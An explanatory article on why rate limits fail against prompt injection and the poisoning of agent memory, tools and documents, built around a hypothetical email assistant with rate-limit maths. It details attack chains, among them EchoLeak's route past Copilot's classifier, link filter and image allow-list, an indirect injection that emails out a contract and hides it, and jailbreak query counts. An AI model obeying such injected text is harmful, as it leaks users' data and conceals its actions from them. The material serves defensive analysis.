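# Why rate limits do not stop prompt injection or the poisoning of memory, tools and documents, and which defences address them

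## How an AI agent reads text, and what a rate limit counts

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests one account, key or network address may send to a service in a given period. Companies that sell access to large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) set these caps, as other web services have for decades. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes instructions into text that a language model will read, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the people who set it to work. Attackers can also leave such instructions, or plain falsehoods, in a saved memory, a shared document or the description of a tool for a model to read later. One request or one stored text can be enough for these attacks to succeed, so a cap on the number of requests does little against them.

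### What goes into the context

A language model takes text as input and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It retains nothing between calls, so the text it receives on each call, known as the context, must contain everything relevant to the task, including the conversation so far. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model can output a request for an action, such as running a search or sending an email. The program around the model then carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

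Suppose a company gives an email assistant of this kind to Dana, who pays its suppliers. The assistant can read her inbox and send mail from her address. A session is one conversation or task, and the program discards the context when it ends. The assistant also has a persistent memory, a file of notes that it writes in one session and reads in later ones. It can search the company's retrieval corpus, a store of contracts, invoices and old correspondence. An outside firm runs its parcel-tracking tool, which connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tool servers.

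One morning Dana asks whether the paper supplier has sent an invoice and whether the price matches the contract. The program then does roughly this:

1. It opens the context with the system prompt, in which the assistant's developer has set out what the assistant is for and what it must not do.
2. It adds the tool descriptions. Each gives a tool's name, a few sentences on what the tool does and when to use it, and the form that a call must take. The outside firm wrote the one for the parcel tracker.
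3. It adds notes from persistent memory, for instance that Dana likes short answers.
4. It adds Dana's question and calls the model, whose output is a request to search the inbox.
5. It runs the search, appends the supplier's email and calls the model again. This time the output is a request for the contract.
6. It looks in the retrieval corpus for the passages closest to that request, appends the best few and calls the model a third time.
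7. It shows Dana the answer and, if the model's output includes a new note, saves the note to memory.

Products differ in the order, and some fetch passages before the first call, but the result is much the same, one long sequence of tokens from at least five authors, including Dana. Special markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than, say, an email. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the weight a model gives them comes from training, with no rule in the surrounding program to enforce it.

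| Part of the context | Who normally writes it | How a stranger's text gets in |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's developer | It should not, unless the developer copies outside text into it |
| User message | Dana | Dana pastes or attaches something that she received |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs each tool | The parcel firm, or an intruder on its server, changes the wording |
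| Saved memories | The assistant, in earlier sessions | The assistant saves a note that draws on a stranger's email |
| Retrieved passages | Colleagues, suppliers, customers | An outsider sends a file or message that the company's system indexes |
| Tool results | Email senders, the parcel firm | Anyone who has Dana's address writes to her |

Researchers have used several of these routes against real products. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, records an August 2024 exercise in which the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot copied incoming email into its search store. Zenity sent one email written to be retrieved when a user later asked about a company's bank details. Copilot then gave the attacker's account in its answer as if it came from a trustworthy document. In another case in the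 catalogue, researchers sent an email to an inbox connected to ChatGPT, and its text led ChatGPT to create or change saved memories that shaped later conversations.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and the confused deputy

In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types instructions meant to override those of its developer. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content, such as an email or a web page, that the agent reads while working for someone else. The security foundation OWASP (2023) makes the same distinction, describing direct injections as overwriting the system prompt and indirect ones as working through inputs from external sources. *LLM Security and Prompt Injection*, an online guide, credits Greshake and colleagues with extending the threat from direct to indirect injection in 2023. It explains that an indirect injection requires only a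 malicious source of data, rather than the malicious user needed for a direct one.

Dana would be attempting direct injection if she typed something to make her assistant reveal its system prompt. An instruction in the paper supplier's email telling the assistant to forward her recent correspondence would be indirect injection, triggered by Dana's own request. The payload is the text that the attacker wants the model to read. It can be an instruction or a false fact, such as a wrong bank account number in an indexed invoice, which works as long as the model treats it as correct.

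Indirect injection is a new form of the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it holds for someone else. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users without that permission could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. This did not violate the access controls, because the compiler had permission to write to the directory and nothing restricted that permission to recording usage statistics.

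Dana's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has permission to read her mail and send messages in her name, and a stranger without those permissions can still email her. MITRE describes a closely matching demonstration, in which Zenity's researchers built a customer-service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and gave it an inbox for customers' requests, access to customer records, and a tool for sending email. They emailed that inbox to find out which tools and sources of knowledge the agent had, then got it to retrieve private customer data and email it out. Microsoft fixed the issue and those prompts no longer work, but MITRE adds that others may.

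### How a token bucket works

Many services enforce their rate limits with a token bucket. The tokens here are permits to send one request, not the word pieces that a model reads. For each account or key, the service keeps a bucket that holds at most *b* permits and starts full. The service adds permits at a steady rate of *r* per second and discards any that don't fit. Each request uses one permit. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses new requests or makes them wait.

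In practice the service stores only the number of permits left for each key after its last request and the time of that request. When a new request arrives, the service adds *r* times the elapsed time to the stored number and caps the total at *b*. If at least one permit is available, the service subtracts one and lets the request through.

From this follows an upper bound. At the start of any stretch of *t* seconds the bucket holds at most *b* permits, and at most *rt* more arrive before the end. Since each request costs one permit, the number of requests that get through is at most

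*b* + *rt*.

Suppose a bucket holds at most ten permits and gains one every six seconds. If the bucket is full at nine o'clock and a script sends 30 requests at once, the service accepts ten and refuses twenty. If the script then uses each new permit as soon as it arrives, another ten requests get through by 9:01, and the total by ten o'clock is 10 + 3600/6 = 610. The capacity limits the size of a burst, but the refill rate determines most of the total over longer periods.

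The bound applies to each bucket separately, so if a service gives every account its own bucket, an attacker with ten accounts has ten times the allowance. MITRE therefore advises operators to count requests by user, key, customer organisation, device or some other authenticated identity, to combine short-term caps with longer-term quotas, and to watch for people who spread requests over many sources, rotate accounts or use stolen credentials. An example from outside AI shows why the identity must be authenticated. SecureDNA, a service that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a confidential database, relies partly on rate limits to stop anyone from working out the database's contents by mass querying. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found that the database's side of the connection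 never verified who was on the other side, so under certain conditions an attacker could pose as a legitimate client and get around the limit. SecureDNA has since adopted their proposed fix.

For an agent, the count also depends on where the limiter is. Dana asked one question, but the program called the model three times, so a limiter in front of the assistant counts one request and a limiter at the company that hosts the model counts three. Some providers also cap the number of word pieces per minute, so a long request in effect uses more permits than a short one. Because a single request can set off many model calls and outside actions, MITRE recommends separate limits on an agent's steps, retries, tool calls and spending. All these limits are calculated from an identity, a time and some measure of size, without regard to what the text says.

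### The attacks that rate limits slow down

Rearranging the bound shows that an attacker who needs *N* requests and has one bucket must wait at least (*N* − *b*)/*r* seconds. This delay can defeat an attack when *N* is large, but there is no delay when *N* is no larger than *b*.

Rate limits are a familiar defence against password guessing. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If an attacker gets five attempts at first and five more each hour, trying every code takes almost 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The account's owner or the operator may well have noticed by then.

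Rate limits are best suited to overload and runaway cost, because the harm there comes from the volume of requests, which is what the limits count. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes an attacker who floods an AI system with ordinary requests, each needing little computation, until it slows down for everyone or its bills climb. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes a "denial of wallet" attack, in which the victim pays a cloud provider for each use and the attacker drives up the number of uses. A request limit is weaker against a few requests that each need a lot of computation, so OWASP adds caps on input size, timeouts and limits on the resources that any one request can take.

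Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, needs many calls for a different reason. The attacker sends a commercial model thousands of prompts and trains their own model on the answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker partly by a query budget, the total number of calls the attacker can make. Rate limits, money and the attacker's skill at evading controls all bound this budget. In the paper's weakest scenario, the attacker sends 5,231 mathematics problems once each. With the bucket in the example above, that would take about 8.7 hours from one account and about 51 minutes from ten. The limit therefore delays the attacker, but not by much unless the operator also notices that the ten accounts belong together. The paper doesn't count the work attackers do on their own machines, such as cleaning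 up the answers and training the copy, because the provider has no control over it.

The same gap appears in the search for adversarial inputs, which are images, files or texts altered so that a model misjudges them. An attacker without access to the model's internals can change the input a little, send it, look at the answer and change it again. MITRE records a red team (a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission) that automated this loop and altered an image, with changes invisible to the human eye, until the model misread it. Each attempt uses a request, so a rate limit slows the loop. In another case, researchers ran a collection of files through Kaspersky's antivirus software, trained a stand-in model on the verdicts, and used the stand-in to search for files that would evade detection. Most of the files they found also got past the real product. A rate limit could have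 slowed collecting the verdicts and the final test, but not the search, because that ran against the stand-in.

### What OWASP and MITRE recommend

OWASP advises "rate limiting and user quotas" in its entry on unbounded consumption, which covers overload, cost and model copying. None of the seven measures in its entry on injection, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, is a cap on requests. The security vendor Strobes summarises the first four as holding the model to a defined task, checking its output against an expected format, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving the application only the privileges it needs. The other three are human approval for risky actions, clear separation of outside content, and regular tests with simulated attacks. In the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, prompt injection is still first and unbounded consumption has risen from tenth in 2025 to sixth, according to SC Media's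 *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

MITRE also links each countermeasure to the attacks it is relevant to. It links query limits to sixteen, nearly all of them of the kinds described above, which are copying a model or extracting its training data, overloading a system, running up costs, and building and testing adversarial inputs. None of the sixteen is prompt injection or the poisoning of an agent's memory, retrieval corpus or tools. In its description of the measure, revised in July 2026, MITRE cautions that query limits "may not protect against attacks that require few requests". An older version, in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, contained only an instruction to limit the number and rate of a user's queries. The links are the compilers' judgement and come without figures for how well any measure works.

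MITRE lists several defences against prompt injection: input and output filters, instructions to the model, safety training, access control, logging, validation of data passed between an agent and its tools, and red-team exercises. It also recommends restricting an agent's use of tools once untrusted text has entered the context. MITRE includes rate limits in two related entries. In one, it suggests limiting the rate of an agent's tool calls as part of isolating the agent's components from each other. In the other, on protecting memory, it includes a limit on how often an agent may update its notes, along with controls on who may write them and a record of where each one came from.

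## Why a cap on requests does not bound an attack that needs only one

MITRE's caution about attacks that need few requests follows from the waiting-time formula, but the formula leaves out three problems that would remain even if a service cut its limits to almost nothing. In indirect injection, the victim's account makes the request, so the attacker's own count stays at zero. Thousands of agents may read the same stored text. An attacker can also do the trial and error on a copy of the target, where the operator's limiter cannot count the attempts.

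### No wait for a single request

When *N*, the number of requests an attacker needs, is large, the wait is close to *N*/*r* seconds. *N* is large for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. GCG adds a string of tokens to the forbidden request, tries many single-token changes to that string, keeps the change that makes the wanted answer most likely, and repeats. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG uses about 256,000 queries by default to produce one string (500 rounds of 512 candidates). That would take about 71 hours at 60 requests a minute, or 256 days at 1,000 a day.

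If an attack needs only one request, an operator can lower the bucket's refill rate from 60 permits a minute to one a day and the request will still go through at once. Blocking it would require a bucket that never holds a permit, which would also block every customer.

A limit also affects the attacker's chance of success, because it restricts the number of tries. Suppose each try works with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is

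1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, the chance of success is 9.6% over ten tries, 50% over 69 and 99.3% over 500, so a cap that holds an attacker to ten tries instead of 500 is worth having. But when *n* is 1, the formula reduces to *p*. A cap on requests does not change *p*, which depends on the model, the payload and any defences between them.

### The victim's account makes the request

Suppose a stranger sends Dana an email containing a hidden instruction, and she later asks her assistant to summarise her new mail. The stranger's text enters the context as a search result. Wherever the rate limiter is, it counts only requests made for Dana and does not track the stranger. The mail server that handled the email may cap how many messages one sender can send, but a single message is well within any such cap.

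MITRE's advice to count requests by authenticated identity is useful against someone who opens ten accounts, but it doesn't help here because Dana's identity is genuine and she did make the request. Lowering her allowance reduces how many hostile emails the assistant reads only by reducing how many emails it reads overall. If the operator suspends the account behind the harmful request, Dana, the victim, loses access to her assistant.

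*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies text that makes a model write extremely long answers. In some of its attack scenarios, a legitimate user's query brings in a polluted document or code repository, and that user pays for the extra output.

Capping the number of messages an agent sends also fails to restrict their content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an agent may send one email per run, and an injected instruction makes it use that email to send the attacker a secret reset code.

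### One stored text has many readers

A web page, shared document or tool description stays where the attacker put it, and each agent that reads it gives the attacker another try. If *M* agents each read the text once and it works on each with probability *p*, the expected number of compromised agents is *pM*. If *p* is 1% and 10,000 agents read a page, the expected number is 100, and the attacker has sent no requests to the services that run them. By comparison, the GCG search would need 256,000 requests to produce one string.

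The 10,000 readings can be spread over time. If 200 agents read the page each day, the total reaches 10,000 in 50 days, and no account needs to send more than its usual traffic.

Outcomes will often be linked when many agents run on the same few models. This does not change the expected number of compromises, but it does change the spread. If the outcomes are independent, at least one compromise is practically certain, and the total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If all the agents run the same model in the same way, the text might work on all of them or none. A 1% chance of 10,000 compromises also averages 100, but 99 times out of 100 there are none. An attacker facing those odds can post several different texts and still send no requests.

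One agent may also read the text repeatedly. Suppose a poisoned invoice has a 1% chance of working each time Dana's assistant retrieves it. If the assistant retrieves it ten times in a year, and each reading is an independent try, the chance that it works at least once is 9.6%. Dana's own requests cause these repeated tries, so a limit on the attacker's requests does not prevent them. A poisoned note in persistent memory can also get repeated tries, because the assistant may load it in many sessions.

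To lower the expected number of victims, a defender has to reduce *p*, or reduce *M* by removing the text or keeping agents away from it.

### Attackers can search on a copy

The 71-hour figure is for an attacker who runs GCG through the target's public interface. This is impossible with most commercial models because the standard method uses gradients (calculations of how each possible token change would affect the output), which require full access to the model. According to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024), the inventors of GCG got around this by running the search on Vicuna, a freely available model, and replaying the finished strings on commercial ones. The strings worked 46% of the time on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's Bard. The operators of those models could observe only the replays, much as Kaspersky could not see the search that researchers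 ran against a stand-in for its antivirus software.

Replay doesn't always work. The success rate on Claude was only 2%, which Hayase and colleagues attribute to Vicuna being a poor stand-in for it. They also tested replay on four pairs of open models, with the aim of making the target model output one exact string rather than just comply with a request, and it never succeeded. When they repeated one of those pairings with live queries to the target model, the success rate was 39%.

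Exact output can matter for agents because a tool call has to follow a set form, and Hayase and colleagues give a malicious plugin call as an example. But they tested harmful sentences, which developers train models to avoid, whereas a request to send mail is routine output for Dana's assistant. Their result therefore probably overstates how hard it is to attack her assistant by replay.

Some researchers now design attacks with rate limits in mind. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) assumes a closed target with enforced limits and an attacker who wants to use as few queries as possible. The attacker finds signals inside an unrelated open model that go with refusal, then uses them to build a small set of candidates to send to the target.

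With an agent, the attacker may not need a stand-in. To attack Dana's assistant, they can subscribe to the same product, connect it to a test inbox and email draft attacks to that inbox until one works. The vendor's limiter counts the test account's requests, but they resemble those of a new customer trying out the assistant, and none of them involves Dana's company. If the agent and its model are both open, the attacker can run the whole system on their own hardware, where the vendor's limiter cannot count any requests.

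### Attacks that still need many tries

Some attacks do require repeated tries on the real target, and a limit slows these down. The simplest is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker randomly scrambles letters and changes capitalisation in a forbidden request, then resends it with fresh changes until the model complies. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested this with 159 harmful requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 variations and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000.

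The bucket in the earlier example holds ten permits and gains one every six seconds. At that rate, trying 10,000 variations of a single forbidden request would take nearly 17 hours, long enough for an operator to notice, but trying 100 would take only nine minutes. It would also cost little. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run with 100 variations on GPT-4o, which succeeded on half the requests.

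These results don't fit the formula with a single value of *p*. To reach 41% after 100 tries, *p* would have to be about 0.5%, and the formula would then give more than 99% after 1,000. Sonnet was still at 78% after 10,000. This is probably because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Suppose one request in ten has a 10% chance per try and the rest have none. The average chance is 1%, so the formula gives 63% after 100 tries, but the true figure can never exceed 10%.

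*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats *p* as unknown and gives it a probability distribution. Averaging over unequal rates tends to produce a power law, in which progress slows as the number of tries grows. Hughes and colleagues fitted such a curve to their data, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the pattern is a clean power law. The expected number of victims, *pM*, is simpler to calculate because it depends only on the average rate. Because the rates are uneven, an operator must set a very tight cap to prevent most of the harm. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successes came within the first 100 tries.

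*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a Best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the attempts differ, which requires some randomness in the prompts, the target or its defences. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent unchanged requests with the model's own randomness turned off, 500 samples brought hardly any improvement.

Other methods need fewer tries because the attacker uses a second language model to revise the request after each refusal. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports that two older methods of this kind, PAIR and TAP, average 35.3 and 26.4 queries per successful jailbreak, and that its own method averages 7.9. These counts include calls to the attacker's model, so the target model receives fewer queries.

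*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven jailbreaks under the same limit of 100 calls to the target. It counted these calls partly because quotas, abuse detection and account suspensions make them scarce for a real attacker. Across five models and 200 harmful requests, Best-of-N succeeded 81.3% of the time and used 42.5 calls on average. ReNeLLM, which used the fewest calls, succeeded 98.7% of the time with an average of 3.9. It needs so few because the attacker's model rewrites and checks each prompt, often several times, before anything reaches the target. An automated judge scored the answers, so the percentages are less certain than those of Hughes and colleagues, who reviewed apparent successes by hand. The paper also introduced a method that succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls, which the example bucket would let through in one minute.

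The table converts these counts into waiting times for one attacker with one account. For simplicity, both buckets hold a single permit.

| Attack | Requests to the target | Wait at 60 a minute | Wait at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, if run through the service | 256,000 | 71 hours | 256 days |
| Best-of-N, long run | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 10 days |
| Best-of-N, short run | 100 | 99 seconds | 2.4 hours |
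| ReNeLLM, average rounded up | 4 | 3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| One stored text | 0 | None | None |

The researchers attacked different models and defined success differently, so the rows don't show one steady improvement. Still, a limit that would have ruled out the longest search in the table hardly affects the methods that need fewer calls. A tight cap may also lead attackers to change methods. On a small Llama model, He and colleagues found TAP ahead of Best-of-N after five calls, 60.5% to 43.5%, but behind it after 100. An attacker with only a few calls would do better with TAP, which does more of its computation on the attacker's side.

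Rate limits help most when the target is already hard to break. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) varied the number of attempts allowed for each of 50 harmful goals. With ten attempts, the attack reached all the goals on one small open model and 96% of them on a larger one, so a cap of ten would have prevented almost nothing. On stronger models, allowing fewer attempts noticeably reduced the attack's success. This is consistent with the formula, since at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time if *p* is 50%, but less than a tenth of the time if *p* is 1%. A rate limit can therefore add to a resistant model's protection, as long as the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. Libon and colleagues cite an allegation by OpenAI that the Chinese company DeepSeek sent queries through third-party routers to hide their origin.

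An operator can also make each query less useful to the attacker. Hayase and colleagues used live queries to make an OpenAI model output 79.6% of 574 harmful target strings exactly, for no more than ten cents each. They relied on the token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned with the text. OpenAI later restricted that information, which made the attack considerably more expensive without changing the number of requests allowed.

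### Probing before the attack

Defenders of rate limits can object that a stored payload seldom works at the first attempt. Real attackers question their target first to study it, and a limiter can count each request this takes. Amit (2026), a researcher at the security company Akamai, supports the premise that attackers need to study their target in *From Recon to Free Flights*. Amit compares generic injection attempts to typing random database commands into a web form, and says both rarely succeed.

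His example is a fictional travel agent called Varda, which must take payment before it books a flight. The attacker first asks for borderline actions and works out the payment rule from Varda's refusals. The attacker then asks more questions to learn the names of the booking and payment tools, the inputs they need and the form of a payment record. Finally, the attacker puts a forged record into the conversation, so Varda treats the flight as paid for. Because Varda is fictional and Akamai sells security products, the example shows how such an attack could work, but not how often attackers need this much preparation.

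A rate limit does hinder attackers who need to question the real system before they attack. It hinders them most when the target is a custom-built agent that outsiders can reach only through authenticated accounts, because they have no copy to practise on. An attacker who needs to ask thousands of questions may run into the limit or attract attention, but learning Varda's rules and tools would probably take dozens of messages, which most customer accounts could send in an afternoon.

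The objection is weaker for an agent that anyone can buy or download, because the attacker can probe a private copy. An attacker can also probe through a channel that the limiter doesn't cover. Zenity's researchers emailed a customer-service agent's inbox to find out what tools it had, and a cap on chat requests would not have counted those emails.

An attacker who has to test a payload against a rate-limited system can reuse the result against many victims. Suppose an untested payload works on 1% of agents, and 500 probes are enough to develop one that works on 5%. With the example bucket, those probes take 49 minutes. If 10,000 agents then read the payload, the expected number of compromises is 500 instead of 100. A limit strict enough to prevent the probing would spare 400 agents, but the untested payload would still compromise the other 100.

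### When one request causes the cost

Miao and colleagues' measurements support OWASP's advice to cap the resources each request can use, as well as the number of requests. Their attack targets reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A short string in front of the question leads the model to start with a phrase of self-doubt and then keep rechecking its work. On a small DeepSeek model, the average answer to a primary-school maths problem grew from 424 tokens to 13,346. A version of the attack that needs no access to the model's internals reached 7,847 tokens.

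They tested the second version on a simulated service with one graphics processor. Queries arrived every two to four seconds for 50 minutes, and one in ten was an attack. The attacker had 20 accounts and five network addresses, alongside 200 ordinary accounts. The table shows how many requests the service was processing at once under some of the defences they tried.

| Setting | Requests in progress |
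|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 |
| Limits per user (20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute) | 16.4 |
| Spending cap per account, attacker switches accounts | 15.6 |
| Blocking of network addresses, attacker switches addresses | 19.3 |
| Cutting off suspicious answers partway | 26.0 |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens on every answer | 6.2 |

The per-user limits achieved so little because each account could send its share of the attacks while staying far below its limit. Fifty minutes at one query every three seconds comes to about 1,000 queries, of which about 100 were attacks. If these were spread evenly over 20 accounts, each account sent one attack every ten minutes, and the limit would have allowed it 200 requests in that time. *ThinkTrap* (2025), which describes a similar attack, also notes that a strict limit such as ten requests a minute still permits slow, steady querying.

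Counting tokens would have been more effective if the attacker had used a single account. Two attacks a minute at 7,847 tokens each use nearly 16,000 tokens, which is above the limit of 10,000. But the attacker used 20 accounts, and each stayed below the limit. The cap on answer length worked better because it applied to every answer, whichever account had asked for it.

That cap didn't bring the service back to normal, since 6.2 requests in progress is still nearly three times the level without an attack. A cap may also be hard to set for larger models that do longer work. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attack raised the average answer to the maths problems from 240 tokens to 2,860, which a cap of 8,192 would not have prevented. On a set of difficult computer tasks, the same model used 5,980 tokens on average without an attack, so the cap would probably have cut off some legitimate answers.

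## Prompt injection in a single request

The calculations so far used an assumed value, usually 1%, for *p*, the chance that a hostile text works on a single reading. The real value varies with the agent, the text and the task. AI companies and outside testers have published measurements, but most cover only some of the steps between the arrival of a hostile text and the harm.

### From an email to a stolen contract

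Suppose a stranger wants to see the contract between Dana's company and its paper supplier. An indirect injection could go like this:

1. The stranger places the payload. They email Dana what looks like a routine enquiry about paper prices, and one passage in it asks the reader to find the contract and send a copy to an outside address.
2. Dana makes an ordinary request. A few days later she asks her assistant whether anyone has written about paper prices. She may never have opened the stranger's email.
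3. The program brings the payload into the context. It searches her inbox, finds that the email matches and appends it.
4. The model treats the passage as an instruction. Its next output should be an answer for Dana, but it is a request to fetch the contract, which the program also appends.
5. The model requests the harmful action, an email to the stranger with the contract in it. The program checks whether the assistant may send mail from Dana's address, finds that it may, and sends the message.
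6. The contract leaves the company. The assistant then answers the question about paper prices, and Dana has no reason to suspect anything unless she looks through her sent mail.

In a direct injection the first three stages become a single message, which the rate limiter counts as one request.

The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is the product of three smaller chances:

*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃

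Here *q*₁ is the chance that the agent reads the text, *q*₂ is the chance that the model obeys the text after reading it, and *q*₃ is the chance that the resulting action goes through. If the assistant reads half of such emails, the model obeys 2% of those it reads, and the program carries out 80% of the actions requested, *p* is 0.8%. Halving any of these probabilities halves *p*. An attacker can raise *q*₁ by writing about something the victim is likely to ask about. The model and the wording of the payload largely determine *q*₂, while *q*₃ depends on the agent's permissions and any checks on its actions.

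Injection tests generally put the hostile text where the agent will read it, which sets *q*₁ to 1. Their results therefore overstate the danger of an email that the assistant might never retrieve.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The fourth stage is possible because of how a language model produces text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far:

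*P*(next token | system prompt, tool descriptions, Dana's question, the stranger's email, …)

The system prompt and the stranger's email are both to the right of the bar, and one calculation uses both. The extra weight that training gives the system prompt can therefore make the model less likely to obey an email, but cannot guarantee that it won't.

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to many databases. A badly written website might insert whatever name a visitor types into a command, between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then some SQL, the database treats that mark as the end of the name and may run the rest as a command.

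The standard fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a gap for the name, and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so nothing in the name can change what the command does.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues against expecting a fix for prompt injection equivalent to parameterised queries for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, he explains that parameterised queries work because databases already process commands and values differently. A model has no such difference to enforce, because for the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from certain places, mark which parts of the context are data, or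 try to detect attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was also a confused deputy, but its developers could have fixed it by making it use its own permission only for the statistics file and the user's permission for everything else. David C argues that no comparable change will fix a language model, so developers have to reduce the likelihood and impact of injection, and should not use a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

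He presents this claim about current models as a strong possibility, and it doesn't settle how small *q*₂ can become. A model that followed the instructions in one hostile email in a million would be safe enough for many offices, even without a guarantee. But an attacker chooses the text, so a low average rate over a set of test attacks is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a wording nobody has tried yet. A parameterised query, by contrast, works for every name that anyone could type.

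Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection because people sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in the data it reads. A customer's name is never supposed to be a command, but Dana may ask her assistant to follow the steps in a supplier's email about returning damaged stock. Even if the email were perfectly labelled as outside text, the assistant could not tell from the label alone which of those steps she would agree to.

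David C also fears a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection if companies now build language models into most of their software without accounting for prompt injection. By around 2010, when SQL injection attacks peaked, SQL was already a core part of many websites, few of which had protected themselves. Years of data leaks followed before better defaults made the attack rare.

### EchoLeak: one email and no click

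In January 2025, Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's private data to an outsider. The flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

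Copilot answers employees' questions from the emails and files they are allowed to read. More than 10,000 businesses had connected it to their Microsoft software by mid-2024. The attacker in EchoLeak has no account with the victim's company and cannot ask Copilot questions. The attacker can only email an employee who sometimes uses Copilot and wait for the employee to ask a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email.

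Zenity had already shown in an August 2024 exercise that an email could put a false bank account into Copilot's answers. Stealing data is harder because the data has to leave the company, and Copilot could not send email. Aim Labs got data out through the answer itself, by having Copilot write a web address with a secret added to the end. Any computer that requests that address sends the secret to the server.

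Several obstacles stood in the way of this plan, and the researchers found a way past each one.

| Obstacle | What it should have prevented | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Emails that give Copilot orders | The email read like a business request to the person who received it |
| Removal of outside links | Answers containing the attacker's address | The filter recognised the usual way to write a link, but missed a format that puts the address on a separate line |
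| The need for a click | Requests that the employee did not intend | The answer contained an image, which the app loads automatically |
| List of approved sites for images | Requests to unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |

The attack only requires an employee to ask Copilot a work question. Copilot then retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive details in its context and writes them into the address of an image. The employee's app tries to load that image through the Teams service, which forwards the request, including the details, to the attacker's server. The email also tells Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would see, at most, what looks like a broken image.

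EchoLeak therefore crossed three boundaries. An outsider's text entered the same context as confidential files, the model's output became a network request, and a trusted Microsoft server carried that request out of the company. Microsoft's controls each examined one item, such as the wording of the email or the name of the site, and none tracked whether an outsider's email was influencing where internal data went. A request counter would have recorded only one incoming email, one employee question and one image request.

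This theft required access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often about injection, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Microsoft began work on a fix in spring 2025 and finished it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the kinds of embedded images and links that were previously overlooked from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, though Copilot will then sometimes miss relevant emails. These changes reduce what gets into the model's context and what can get out, but the model still has no boundary between instructions and data, and the attack would work again if there were another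 route for data to leave the company.

Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak maliciously. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use, which is a little strong for a flaw that researchers demonstrated and Microsoft then fixed. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The researchers themselves make a narrower claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that EchoLeak is the first AI vulnerability that needs no click from the victim. Their demonstration shows that the whole attack chain could work, but not how often it would have worked across the thousands of companies using Copilot.

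### What public competitions found

Estimating how often injections work takes many attempts against many agents. The largest collections of attempts come from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an early competition that tested 50 agents from ten AI developers. Participants got every agent to break its rules, with 60,000 violations in total, or about one for every 25 chats. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, which helps attackers who practise on a different model from their target.

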